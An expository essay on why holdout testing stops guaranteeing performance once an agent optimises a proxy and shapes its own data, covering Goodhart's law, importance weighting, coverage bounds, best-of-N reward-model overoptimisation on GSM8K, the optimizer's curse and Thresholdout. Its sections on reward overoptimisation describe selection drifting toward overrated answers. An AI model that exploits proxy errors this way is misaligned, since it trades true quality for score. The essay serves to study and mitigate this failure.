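# Why the overfitting analogy breaks down for agents that choose their own test distribution

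## What does a holdout test guarantee, and under what assumptions?

A statistical model overfits when it matches the data used to train it much better than it matches new data of the same kind. Overfitting is a constant risk in machine learning, where a computer selects a prediction rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The standard defence is to keep some examples out of the selection and test the finished rule on them afterwards.

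People who write about artificial intelligence, schools or governments often use overfitting as an analogy for a broader problem. Someone wants something that is hard to measure, the true objective, so they pursue a score that is easier to measure, the proxy. As the score rises, the true objective improves for a while, then stops improving and sometimes gets worse. If over-optimising a proxy is a kind of overfitting, then a holdout test, the standard defence against overfitting, should catch it. That inference needs care when the optimiser is an agent, a system whose actions change what it meets next. This section starts with what a holdout test guarantees for a system that only makes predictions.

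### Lucky archers and fresh examples

*Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares learning to choosing one archer for a competition after giving each candidate a single trial shot. The archers are candidate prediction rules, the trial shots are their results on the training set (the examples used for selection), and the competition is the next new case. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include a good archer, but also more likely to include a bad one who hits the bullseye by luck and is selected.

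The same textbook gives an extreme case, in which someone tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. Suppose there are 200 students, the training set holds 100 draws from them, and the candidates are all the possible ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the 200 ID numbers. One of those candidates is bound to fit the training set perfectly. But for the students outside the training set, who make up at least half of the total, it can do no better than a coin toss. Its expected error across all 200 students is therefore at least 25 per cent, even though its error on the training set is zero.

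Designers can expose the gap with a holdout, a set of examples that they keep out of training and use only to estimate performance. According to Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 writers around 1959 and shared them with other laboratories. Woody Bledsoe at Sandia then trained a recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, possibly the first split of its kind. The recogniser got about 60 per cent of the test characters wrong, an estimate not biased by training on them. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) calls splitting the data the one simple trick on which machine learning depends.

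### The guarantee in numbers

A holdout test works because the rule is fixed before the holdout examples are used. Each example is then interchangeable with any future case, so testing the rule on it is like tossing a biased coin that comes up "error" with a probability equal to the rule's true error rate. The holdout error rate is the average of those tosses, and the only remaining question is how far that average can be from the true rate.

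Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. Write $L$ for the true error rate, $\hat{L}$ for the error rate on the holdout, and $n$ for the number of holdout examples. Then for any margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{L} - L| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable risk $\delta$ and solving for the margin gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

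With 10,000 holdout examples and a 5 per cent risk, the margin of error is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points either way. A model that errs on 8 per cent of the holdout therefore has a true error rate between 6.6 and 9.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, which no analysis of that sample can remove. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples.

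The formula includes no property of the model, so it applies to a model with four parameters or a trillion, trained by any method, even one that nobody understands. This is why the field came to rely on holdout tests to settle disputes about how well models perform. Hardt and Recht describe the resulting culture as trial and error in which anything goes during training, as long as the test result looks good.

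The margin grows slowly with the number of models tested on the same holdout, provided that the designers fixed all the models in advance. The chance that at least one of $M$ estimates falls outside the margin is at most the sum of the separate chances. This is called a union bound, and it changes the formula only by replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2M/\delta)$. The margin grows from 1.4 points for one model to about 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million.

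With enough candidates, the margin becomes too wide to guarantee anything useful. In the birthday example, with $2^{200}$ candidates and 100 examples, it is above 80 percentage points. Seldin's general rule is that control can fail once the richness of the selection grows exponentially with the number of examples used to check it. The training set fails as a test because the learner has used it to choose among too many rules.

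### What the guarantee assumes

The formula is a theorem, so whatever can go wrong has to go wrong in its assumptions. Two are in every textbook: a single fixed distribution produces both the holdout and the future cases, and the draws are independent of one another. (A distribution here is just a statement of how often each kind of case turns up.)

Seldin illustrates the need for a fixed distribution with a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where accuracy can drop dramatically even though both are in English. Statisticians call this covariate shift when the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. In research, the training and test data often share a distribution because someone arranged it. MNIST, for decades the standard collection of handwritten digits, comes from American government data in which Census Bureau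 employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits. According to Hardt and Recht, MNIST's creators mixed the two sources before splitting them again. This made the test set match the training set, but the test could no longer measure how well a model trained on the employees' handwriting would read the students'.

The independence assumption is easier to overlook. Ten thousand photographs of one street on one afternoon are closer to a single example than to ten thousand independent ones, so a margin of 1.4 points computed from them is not valid. With dependent data, the measured error may converge to the true error more slowly than the formula implies, or not at all.

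The holdout must also have had no influence on the model. Whether this holds depends on how researchers use the data, not on what they call it. In one of Seldin's examples, a researcher tests a simple classifier on the reserved data, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead, and keeps the network because it scores better on the same data. The network's score is biased because the researcher used the test set to choose the network. The union bound does not correct this bias, because it covers only models fixed beforehand, and the researcher turned to the network after seeing the classifier's score. Yet Dwork and colleagues (2015) observe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that practitioners rarely use a holdout only once, and a separate body of theory deals with this adaptive reuse.

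The last assumption is that mistakes made during the test do no harm. It is rarely stated because it is so obviously true in ordinary prediction, where the holdout is a record of cases that are already over. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs a 2,000-kroner call-out. When an alarm misses a fire in the records, the miss doesn't burn down a house, and the designers can measure the error and keep working on the alarm.

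The same holdout test can bound the fire alarm's error rate tightly but the average cost of its errors only very loosely. Hoeffding's inequality requires losses with a known minimum and maximum, and its margin is proportional to the difference between them. For error rates, the range is 0 to 1. If the designers want the average cost in kroner instead, the range is 0 to 3,000,000, and 10,000 test cases leave a margin of roughly 41,000 kroner per case, about twenty times the price of a call-out.

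### Overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In a 2022 essay, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that overfitting is an instance of this law, and that what researchers know about overfitting should therefore help with the problems Goodhart's law describes.

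His argument starts from ordinary practice. A researcher wants an image classifier that is accurate on the test images. Training on those images would be cheating, and accuracy is hard to optimise directly because it changes in jumps. So the researcher optimises a proxy objective, a smoother score, on a proxy dataset of other images. At first, the proxy score and test accuracy improve together. Once training has exhausted the improvements that help both, only the proxy score keeps improving.

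Sohl-Dickstein then argues that if the optimisation continues, performance on the goal often gets worse, and sometimes ends up far worse than if nobody had optimised anything. He calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law and distinguishes it from overfitting in the narrow sense, which means only that the proxy looks better than the goal. He illustrates it with a small experiment in which he fitted models of different sizes to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters was too weak to hit every point but drew a sensible curve. The model with 10,000 parameters hit every point and ran smoothly between them. The model with exactly 10 parameters also hit every point but swung wildly everywhere else.

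The remedies in the essay are those of machine learning, each with a suggested counterpart in society:

| In machine learning | Suggested counterpart |
|---|---|
| Collect training examples that resemble the cases met in use | Rewrite laws and incentives so that they reward the real goal |
| Penalise extreme parameter values | Charge a small fee for every email |
| Add random noise during training | Give school tests on unannounced dates |
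| Stop training when error on held-back data starts to rise | Limit the time between a call for proposals and the deadline |
| Use a much smaller model | Cap campaign spending |
| Use a much larger model | Invest in basic research on clean energy |

Sohl-Dickstein offers many of these suggestions half-playfully, and warns that blindly making institutions better at pursuing misaligned goals would be a terrible idea, even though the same approach works well for neural networks. The list is a good source of ideas but weaker evidence that the defences carry over. For example, he calls early stopping the single most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. It works because the held-back data give a running measurement of something close to the goal, so designers can see when progress on the proxy starts to hurt. A deadline for grant proposals also stops the effort, but its date is chosen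 without any such measurement.

The phrase "a proxy objective on a proxy dataset" covers two gaps, and a holdout test addresses only one of them. Testing on fresh examples shows whether a good score on the training data carries over to new data, but not whether the score measures the right thing. A school that drills its pupils for a standardised test can use an unseen paper to check whether their marks will hold up on the day, but it still won't know whether they are well educated.

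### Noise and unfamiliar territory

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law, and two of them show where the comparison with overfitting holds.

In what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true objective plus a random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. Suppose the objective and the error both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and the same spread. An option that scores 3 on the proxy is then worth 1.5 on average, and an option that scores 4 is worth 2. The option with the higher score is still the right choice, but it is worth less on average than its score, an effect Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable for any inexact measure. A holdout test corrects the estimate of the option's value without improving the option, just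 as the lucky archer's second shot corrects the club's estimate of the archer's skill.

Noise of this kind does not easily produce the strong version of Goodhart's law. The essay *Constructing Goodhart* looks for a simple model in which optimising the proxy does worse than not optimising at all, and reports that one is surprisingly hard to find, because with plain random error more optimisation still improves the true objective on average in a wide range of cases. Sohl-Dickstein similarly remarks that selection for lucky errors explains why the gap between proxy and goal widens, but not why performance on the goal declines.

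In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into states unlike those in which anyone observed the relation between proxy and objective. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the proxy can then fail. The first is model insufficiency, in which the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough over the observed range. Suppose the true objective is $x - x^2/100$ and all the observations lie between $x = 0$ and $x = 5$. In that range the proxy $x$ is never off by more than 0.25. But an optimiser that maximises the proxy over values up to 200 will choose $x = 200$, where the proxy is 200 and the true objective is −200. The second is a change in regime, in which the relation itself is different outside the observed range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

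The strong version can therefore arise in two situations that are indistinguishable from the proxy alone. Sohl-Dickstein's ten-parameter curve fails between and around its data points, so a holdout from the same range would reveal the problem. The proxy "$x$" fails at 200, so a holdout drawn from 0 to 5 would not reveal this, however large it was.

### From predicting to acting

A classifier that sorts photographs does not choose its photographs, but a doctor or machine that treats one patient over several months influences which conditions it later has to treat. The patient's condition at each visit is a state, and the rule for picking a treatment in each state is a policy. The state distribution is how often each state comes up under that policy. It depends on the policy because each treatment alters the patient's condition at the next visit.

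Seldin writes that the generalisation guarantees do not apply where a deployed algorithm changes its own environment. In his example, a model predicts congestion on a network link from past data, the operators reroute traffic based on its predictions, and the rerouting invalidates those predictions.

An agent of this kind violates every assumption behind the 1.4 points. The state distribution isn't fixed, because it changes when the policy changes. The draws aren't independent, because each state depends on the previous state and the action taken there. An agent that learns as it goes also generates its own data, and gets none about actions it never tries. Trying an action can also do harm, in the doctor's case to the patient.

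## Why can a proxy pass its test and fail once an agent acts on it?

Statisticians have better-developed methods for correcting for a change in distribution than for the failure of the other assumptions that an acting agent breaks. If a system only predicts, they can often correct its test result for a change in the inputs. The correction also shows what the old data must contain for any such method to work.

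### Correcting a test for a known shift

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 10,000 old records, nine in ten of them from patients under 60. The model misdiagnosed 5 per cent of the younger patients and 20 per cent of the older ones, so its overall error rate was 6.5 per cent. The hospital then installs the model in a clinic where half the patients are over 60, and the error rate will rise to 12.5 per cent. This is covariate shift, because the illness looks the same in both places and only the mix of patients differs.

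The hospital can work out the 12.5 per cent without collecting a single new record. For each kind of patient, it divides the share in the clinic by the share in the records. This is the density ratio, which is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for older patients and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for younger ones. Counting each record that many times makes the old data imitate the new population. In general, for any loss $\ell(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

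Statisticians call this importance weighting, and they use it for training as well as testing. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that, with plenty of data, the density ratio is the best training weight when the model's form cannot match the true relation. When the form is right, unweighted training is best, because the model can learn the same relation from either population. A proxy is only approximate, so it matters where its data came from. For testing, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, which removes the bias that a shift introduces into ordinary validation.

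The correction makes the estimate less precise. By a standard rule of thumb, the 10,000 weighted records are only as informative as 3,600 records from the clinic, because the small group of older patients now carries half the total weight. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) explains that when the mismatch is large, most weights shrink towards zero, a few become huge, and the estimate has high variance.

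The method fails if the records contain no older patients. The density ratio for older patients would require division by zero, and there would be no records to apply it to. The younger patients' records get a weight of 0.5, so the weighted error rate is 2.5 per cent, which is further from 12.5 per cent than the uncorrected rate would be.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved the general version. If the old data cover every kind of case in the new population, weighting with the exact density ratio gives the true expected loss. If some kinds are missing, and the loss is always positive, weighting gives a figure that is too low for every possible model. Their remedy requires new labelled examples from the missing region. They also point out that the usual statistical tests can detect a change in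 distribution, but are poor at detecting whether the new cases include kinds missing from the old data.

### How wrong can a tested proxy be?

The clinic's patients are older for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes. The shift could just as easily have been towards patients whom the model diagnoses well. An agent that optimises a proxy causes a different kind of shift, because it moves towards options that the proxy scores highly. Some score highly because they are good and others because the proxy overrates them, and the agent can't tell which from the score alone.

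A short calculation shows how much damage such a shift can do. Write $\hat{r}(y)$ for the proxy's score of an output $y$ and $r(y)$ for its true value. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, whose outputs the designers used to test the proxy, and let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent ends up with after optimising. The proxy's mean squared test error is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[(\hat{r}-r)^2\right]$$

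The other ingredient is the coverage coefficient, the average density ratio under the new policy:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

It is 1 if the agent behaves exactly like the base policy, and it grows as the agent concentrates on outputs that the base policy rarely produces. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat{r}-r| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,|\hat{r}-r|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[(\hat{r}-r)^2\right]} = \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

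The first step is importance weighting. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The last step holds because averaging the squared ratio under the old policy is the same as averaging the ratio itself under the new one. (In the hospital example $C$ is about 2.8, and dividing 10,000 by 2.8 gives the 3,600 records.)

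The proxy's expected error on the agent's own behaviour is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, the square root of the coverage coefficient times the test error. A holdout test estimates $\varepsilon^2$ but gives no information about $C$, which depends on what the agent does after the test.

The bound can be exact. Suppose 1 per cent of the base policy's outputs have a true value of 0 but receive a proxy score of 1, and the proxy is perfectly accurate on the rest. Its mean squared test error is 0.01. A holdout of 10,000 outputs would contain about 100 of the misscored ones, and the designers would estimate the error correctly. Now suppose the agent produces only misscored outputs, in the same proportions as the base policy. Each is 100 times as likely as before, so $C = 100$, and the bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. The actual error is also 1, the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1.

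It's natural to hope that a cleverer algorithm could avoid this with the same proxy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on that hope. They consider every algorithm that can sample from the base policy and look up proxy scores, with no cap on computing power. Take any coverage level $C$ of at least 16 that is attainable in the problem. Then for each algorithm there is a true objective, a proxy with test error $\varepsilon^2$ and a comparison policy with coverage of at most $C$, such that the algorithm does worse than the comparison policy by at least

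$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, the algorithm loses at least 0.1. This is a worst-case result, and the loss with a particular proxy may be much smaller. The bound holds because many different true objectives are consistent with the same scores and the same average error, and more computation does not reveal which one is real.

### Choosing the best of many samples

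Best-of-N sampling, a very simple optimisation method, leads to almost the same behaviour as the agent in the example, which produced only faulty outputs, so the example is less contrived than it may seem. In this method, a language model (a system that generates text) writes $N$ answers to a question, a learned proxy called a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The language model itself never changes. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

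If faulty answers get the highest scores, best-of-N will return one whenever the sample contains one. With faulty answers making up 1 per cent of the total, the chance of that is $1 - 0.99^N$. To see what happens to quality, suppose also that the true values of the other answers are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9:

| Answers sampled ($N$) | Chance that the chosen answer is faulty | Average proxy score | Average true value |
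|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In the table, the proxy score keeps rising as $N$ increases. The true value rises until $N$ is about 10, then falls sharply, ending far below the value of a single random answer. This is the strong version of Goodhart's law, and it occurs even though the test error on the base policy's answers is 0.01 throughout.

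The general pattern follows from the bound. An answer's chance of being the winner is at most $N$ times its chance of turning up in a single draw. The density ratio therefore never exceeds $N$, and neither does the coverage coefficient, so the proxy's expected error on the chosen answer is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. (Measured by KL divergence, the same shift is much smaller, a little under $\ln N$ nats.)

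Huang and colleagues turned this into a statement about performance. With true values between 0 and 1, and up to a constant factor, best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy with coverage coefficient $C$ by at most

$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

once $N$ is large enough to make the first term small. That term shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. They proved that this growth is real in some problems and does not come from loose mathematics.

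Even with the ideal $N$, the worst-case shortfall is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best any method can achieve is of order $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Finding the ideal $N$ also requires knowing where the true value peaks, which the proxy score does not show.

### Accuracy on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in real models. They used GSM8K, a standard set of primary-school word problems, because the true objective is easy to check when each answer is either right or wrong. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem with several small language models, drew random subsets of different sizes, and used reward models to select the highest-scoring answer from each subset.

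With the weakest reward model, OASST, accuracy rose at first and then fell as $N$ increased, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising. By $N = 8{,}192$, best-of-N with OASST was less accurate than taking one random answer, but with ARMO-RM, a stronger reward model, it was still far more accurate. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K as a percentage of each language model's starting accuracy, with standard errors of at most 2 points.

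| Language model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimistic method | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

ARMO-RM makes mistakes, as OASST does, but its results were good where OASST's were bad. On a problem that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so a larger sample could only help. Whether heavy optimisation does harm depends on where the proxy's errors are, and especially on whether they are among the top scores, which an average error rate doesn't show.

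The "pessimistic method" in the table is an algorithm that Huang and colleagues designed to avoid the fall. Pessimism here means giving less credit to answers for which the proxy has little support. Instead of always taking the top scorer, the algorithm picks each answer with probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\cdot\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat{r}(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The algorithm never picks answers that score below the threshold $\lambda$. Above it, an answer's probability rises in proportion to its score, and $\lambda$ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The designers choose $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the agent closer to the base policy. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, however many samples the algorithm draws.

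In the example with 1 per cent of faulty answers, setting $\beta$ to 0.07 makes a faulty answer 6.4 times as likely, so the algorithm returns one about 6 per cent of the time. The average true value is about 0.73, almost as good as best-of-10. It stays at about that level as $N$ grows, while the average for best-of-500 is only 0.01. Huang and colleagues proved that with a suitable $\beta$, the algorithm's shortfall matches their lower bound up to a constant factor.

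The pessimistic method's practical advantage is narrower than the theorem might suggest. The ideal $\beta$ depends on the test error and the coverage coefficient, which the designers may not know. In the experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ did about as well. Pessimism mainly protects designers who cannot tell when to stop increasing $N$, but it loses some performance when the proxy is good, as with Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM.

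In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that the algorithm is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers as equally suspect. They instead penalise each answer individually. They train a small neural network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably atypical, so they subtract a penalty from its score in proportion to the prediction error.

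On GSM8K, with a different Llama model and OASST as the proxy, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3 per cent accuracy and fell to 71.5 per cent at $N = 512$. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at $N = 512$.

The method did less well on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks unlike those Yu and colleagues had trained their predictor on. Ordinary best-of-N fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent, and the penalised version fell from 18.5 to 11.0. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1 per cent at $N = 512$. On these tasks the proxy did more harm than good, and the penalty only partly offset the harm.

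### Selection for error

Decision analysts described part of this problem long before reward models existed, and in 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse. Their opening example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth 0. An analyst estimates the value of each with normally distributed errors that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is unbiased, or right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who always takes the top-rated option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

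The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's. Its true value is no higher than the truly best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which is 0 on average.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the analyst then picks the best one more often. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the 2006 paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* corrects the figure to 0.54, even though the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

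Errors that all the options share do less damage. If an oil company overestimates the size of a field, it overrates every plan for drilling it, and the ranking of the plans may not change.

This resembles the problem of an archer who hits the target by luck, which a second shot can reveal. But scoring the same answer again with a frozen reward model gives the same number, including the same error. The designers have to find out the true value of the answers that the agent now selects, and a holdout of the base policy's answers contains few or none of those.

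In Smith and Winkler's example, the options are equally good, so the manager is disappointed but has not chosen badly. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives a case where the choice itself is bad. The article credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the term, which refers to the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Suppose five actions are worth $10 each, and an agent's estimates of them are off by about $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, but the agent knows so little about them that its estimates are off by about $100.

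All ten estimates are unbiased, but the agent will choose one of the bad actions about 90 per cent of the time, because only very uncertain estimates can produce very high scores by chance. It loses $17 on average, compared with $5 if it chose at random.

This is why selecting for high scores can do much more harm than noise alone. If the proxy's errors are the same size everywhere, as in the bell-curve example of regressional Goodhart, the option with the highest score is still the best choice in expectation. But if the errors are larger in unfamiliar cases, searching for high scores leads the agent to those cases.

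Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the analyst's prior belief, with the most uncertain estimates shrunk most. This would work for the agent in the example if it knew how poor its estimates of the bad actions were. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get the necessary probabilities. Arbital extends this objection, arguing that if the agent's beliefs about its own uncertainty contain mistakes, a wide enough search will also find options that look good because of those mistakes. The BigBench-Hard results are consistent with this concern, since the penalty worked less well on tasks it wasn't trained for.

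Arbital also predicts that the curse will worsen as AI systems become more powerful, because they will search more options. The GSM8K experiments support this for OASST but not for ARMO-RM, where searching through thousands of answers still helped. The Arbital article says that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse. The coverage bound partly answers this by showing that the proxy's expected error stays small as long as $C\varepsilon^2$ is small. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the high scores are errors.

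### Designed proteins

Selection for error also occurs without an AI agent. A protein engineer measures how brightly some proteins glow, trains a model to predict brightness from sequence, and searches for new sequences with high predicted brightness. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls the result feedback covariate shift.

The relation between a protein's sequence and its brightness is physical, so it stays fixed, as in ordinary covariate shift. But the choice of new sequences now depends on the training data, including its chance features. If measurement noise makes one mutation look better than it is, the model's predictions for that mutation will be too high, and the engineer will design more proteins that contain it.

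The engineer has two advantages over someone who faces an ordinary distribution shift. First, she runs the design procedure herself and often knows how the training sequences were generated, so she can calculate the density ratio instead of estimating it. Second, she can set aside some measured proteins before training. Once the model is fixed, those proteins and the new designs are independent, and importance weighting works again.

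Fannjiang and colleagues use density ratios to put a range around each prediction. They prove that the range contains the true value in at least a chosen share of repetitions of the whole procedure, such as 90 per cent. The proof requires that the training process could have produced every sequence that the design procedure might propose.

To check the method, the researchers used a dataset in which another team had measured all 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein. They trained models on between 96 and 384 of the variants and varied how strongly the design procedure favoured high predictions. For red fluorescence, the average prediction kept rising as they increased this pressure, so an engineer who looked only at the predictions would have seen no reason to stop. But the ranges around the predictions widened so quickly that, beyond a moderate level of pressure, fewer of the designs were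 reliably brighter than one of the natural parent proteins.

A second experiment used more than 8.5 million variants of a virus shell that researchers hope to use in gene therapy. The average true quality of the designs kept improving as the pressure increased, so the proxy was still useful. But at the highest pressure, more than 17 per cent of the designs received an infinite range, meaning the held-out data could not rule out any value for them. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest stopping at a lower pressure, where almost all the ranges are still finite. The engineer gives up some expected quality but can still check the predictions against data.

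Fannjiang and colleagues list self-driving cars that rely on computer vision as another case of feedback covariate shift. A car's designers can't calculate the density ratio the way the protein engineer does, because how often the car encounters each scene depends on its earlier steering and other drivers' reactions as well as its rule for choosing its next move.

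## Does the theory of reused test sets solve the problem?

The protein engineer could trust her held-out proteins because she fixed her model before testing it on them. Developers of AI systems usually return to the same held-out data many times and let each result guide what they try next. Since 2014, theorists have worked out how much held-out data can be reused in this way before the results become unreliable. Their findings are strong enough to raise the question of whether they also make the test reliable for an agent that optimises a proxy.

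### Freedman's paradox

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated a researcher looking for variables that predict an outcome. The researcher tested many variables, kept those that looked statistically significant, and fitted a model to them using the same data. None of the variables was related to the outcome, but the final model still showed significant relationships. This result, known as Freedman's paradox, occurs because the standard significance test assumes that the researcher chose the variables without looking at the data.

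A holdout doesn't help if the researcher uses it both to choose attributes and to test the classifier. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* shows this with a similar experiment. The simulated analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example has 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. The analyst keeps an attribute only if it correlates with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each. She then builds a classifier that predicts the label by a vote of 500 of the remaining attributes. It is right more than 63 per cent of the time on both the training set and the holdout, but only 50 per cent of the time on fresh data.

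A short calculation gives the same figure. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck, and their average correlation with the label in the holdout is about 0.015. One such attribute barely predicts the label, but the combined vote of 500 favours the correct label by 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so it is correct 63 per cent of the time.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) posed this as a general problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst asks a series of questions about a population whose answers are averages, such as a model's error rate. The analysis is adaptive because she can choose each question based on earlier answers. The answers all come from a single set of examples, drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

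If an analyst fixes her questions in advance, the union bound shows that the number of examples she needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If she chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and those answers are plain averages over the dataset, then in the worst case the number of examples grows in direct proportion to the number of questions. Reusing the data is then no better than collecting fresh data for each question, because the averages let her reconstruct almost the whole dataset and ask a question for which it is unrepresentative.

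### Thresholdout

The remedy in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can do whatever she likes with the training set. When she submits a question, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
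3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst could have computed this herself, so she learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the difference is larger, she has overfitted. The algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout, and the accuracy it reported was valid to within the 0.04 threshold. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

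The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, a property that computer scientists first defined to protect people whose records are in a database. Take any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in a single example. An algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every possible output $y$,

$$\Pr[A(S)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')=y]$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, the output reveals almost nothing about whether a particular example was in the data. This limits overfitting because an analyst needs to know something about which examples the holdout contains to find a question whose answer on the holdout is wrong.

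Two further properties make the argument work however the analyst chooses her questions. Nothing she does with a private answer can make it less private, so a question based on private answers is itself private. When she receives several private answers, their values of $\varepsilon$ at worst add up. For a question chosen this way, with $\varepsilon$ no larger than the margin $\tau$, the chance that the average over $n$ holdout examples is off by $\tau$ or more is at most $6e^{-n\tau^2}$. Hoeffding's bound for a question fixed in advance is $2e^{-2n\tau^2}$, so choosing questions adaptively requires roughly twice as much data.

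Thresholdout's full guarantee covers a whole series of $m$ questions. With a budget of $B$ detected cases of overfitting and a tolerable risk $\beta$, all the answers are within $\tau$ of the truth if, leaving out constants and smaller factors,

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\sqrt{B}$$

The fraction is what $m$ questions fixed in advance would require. So the number of questions can grow exponentially with $n$, as long as the analyst overfits fewer than about $n^2$ times.

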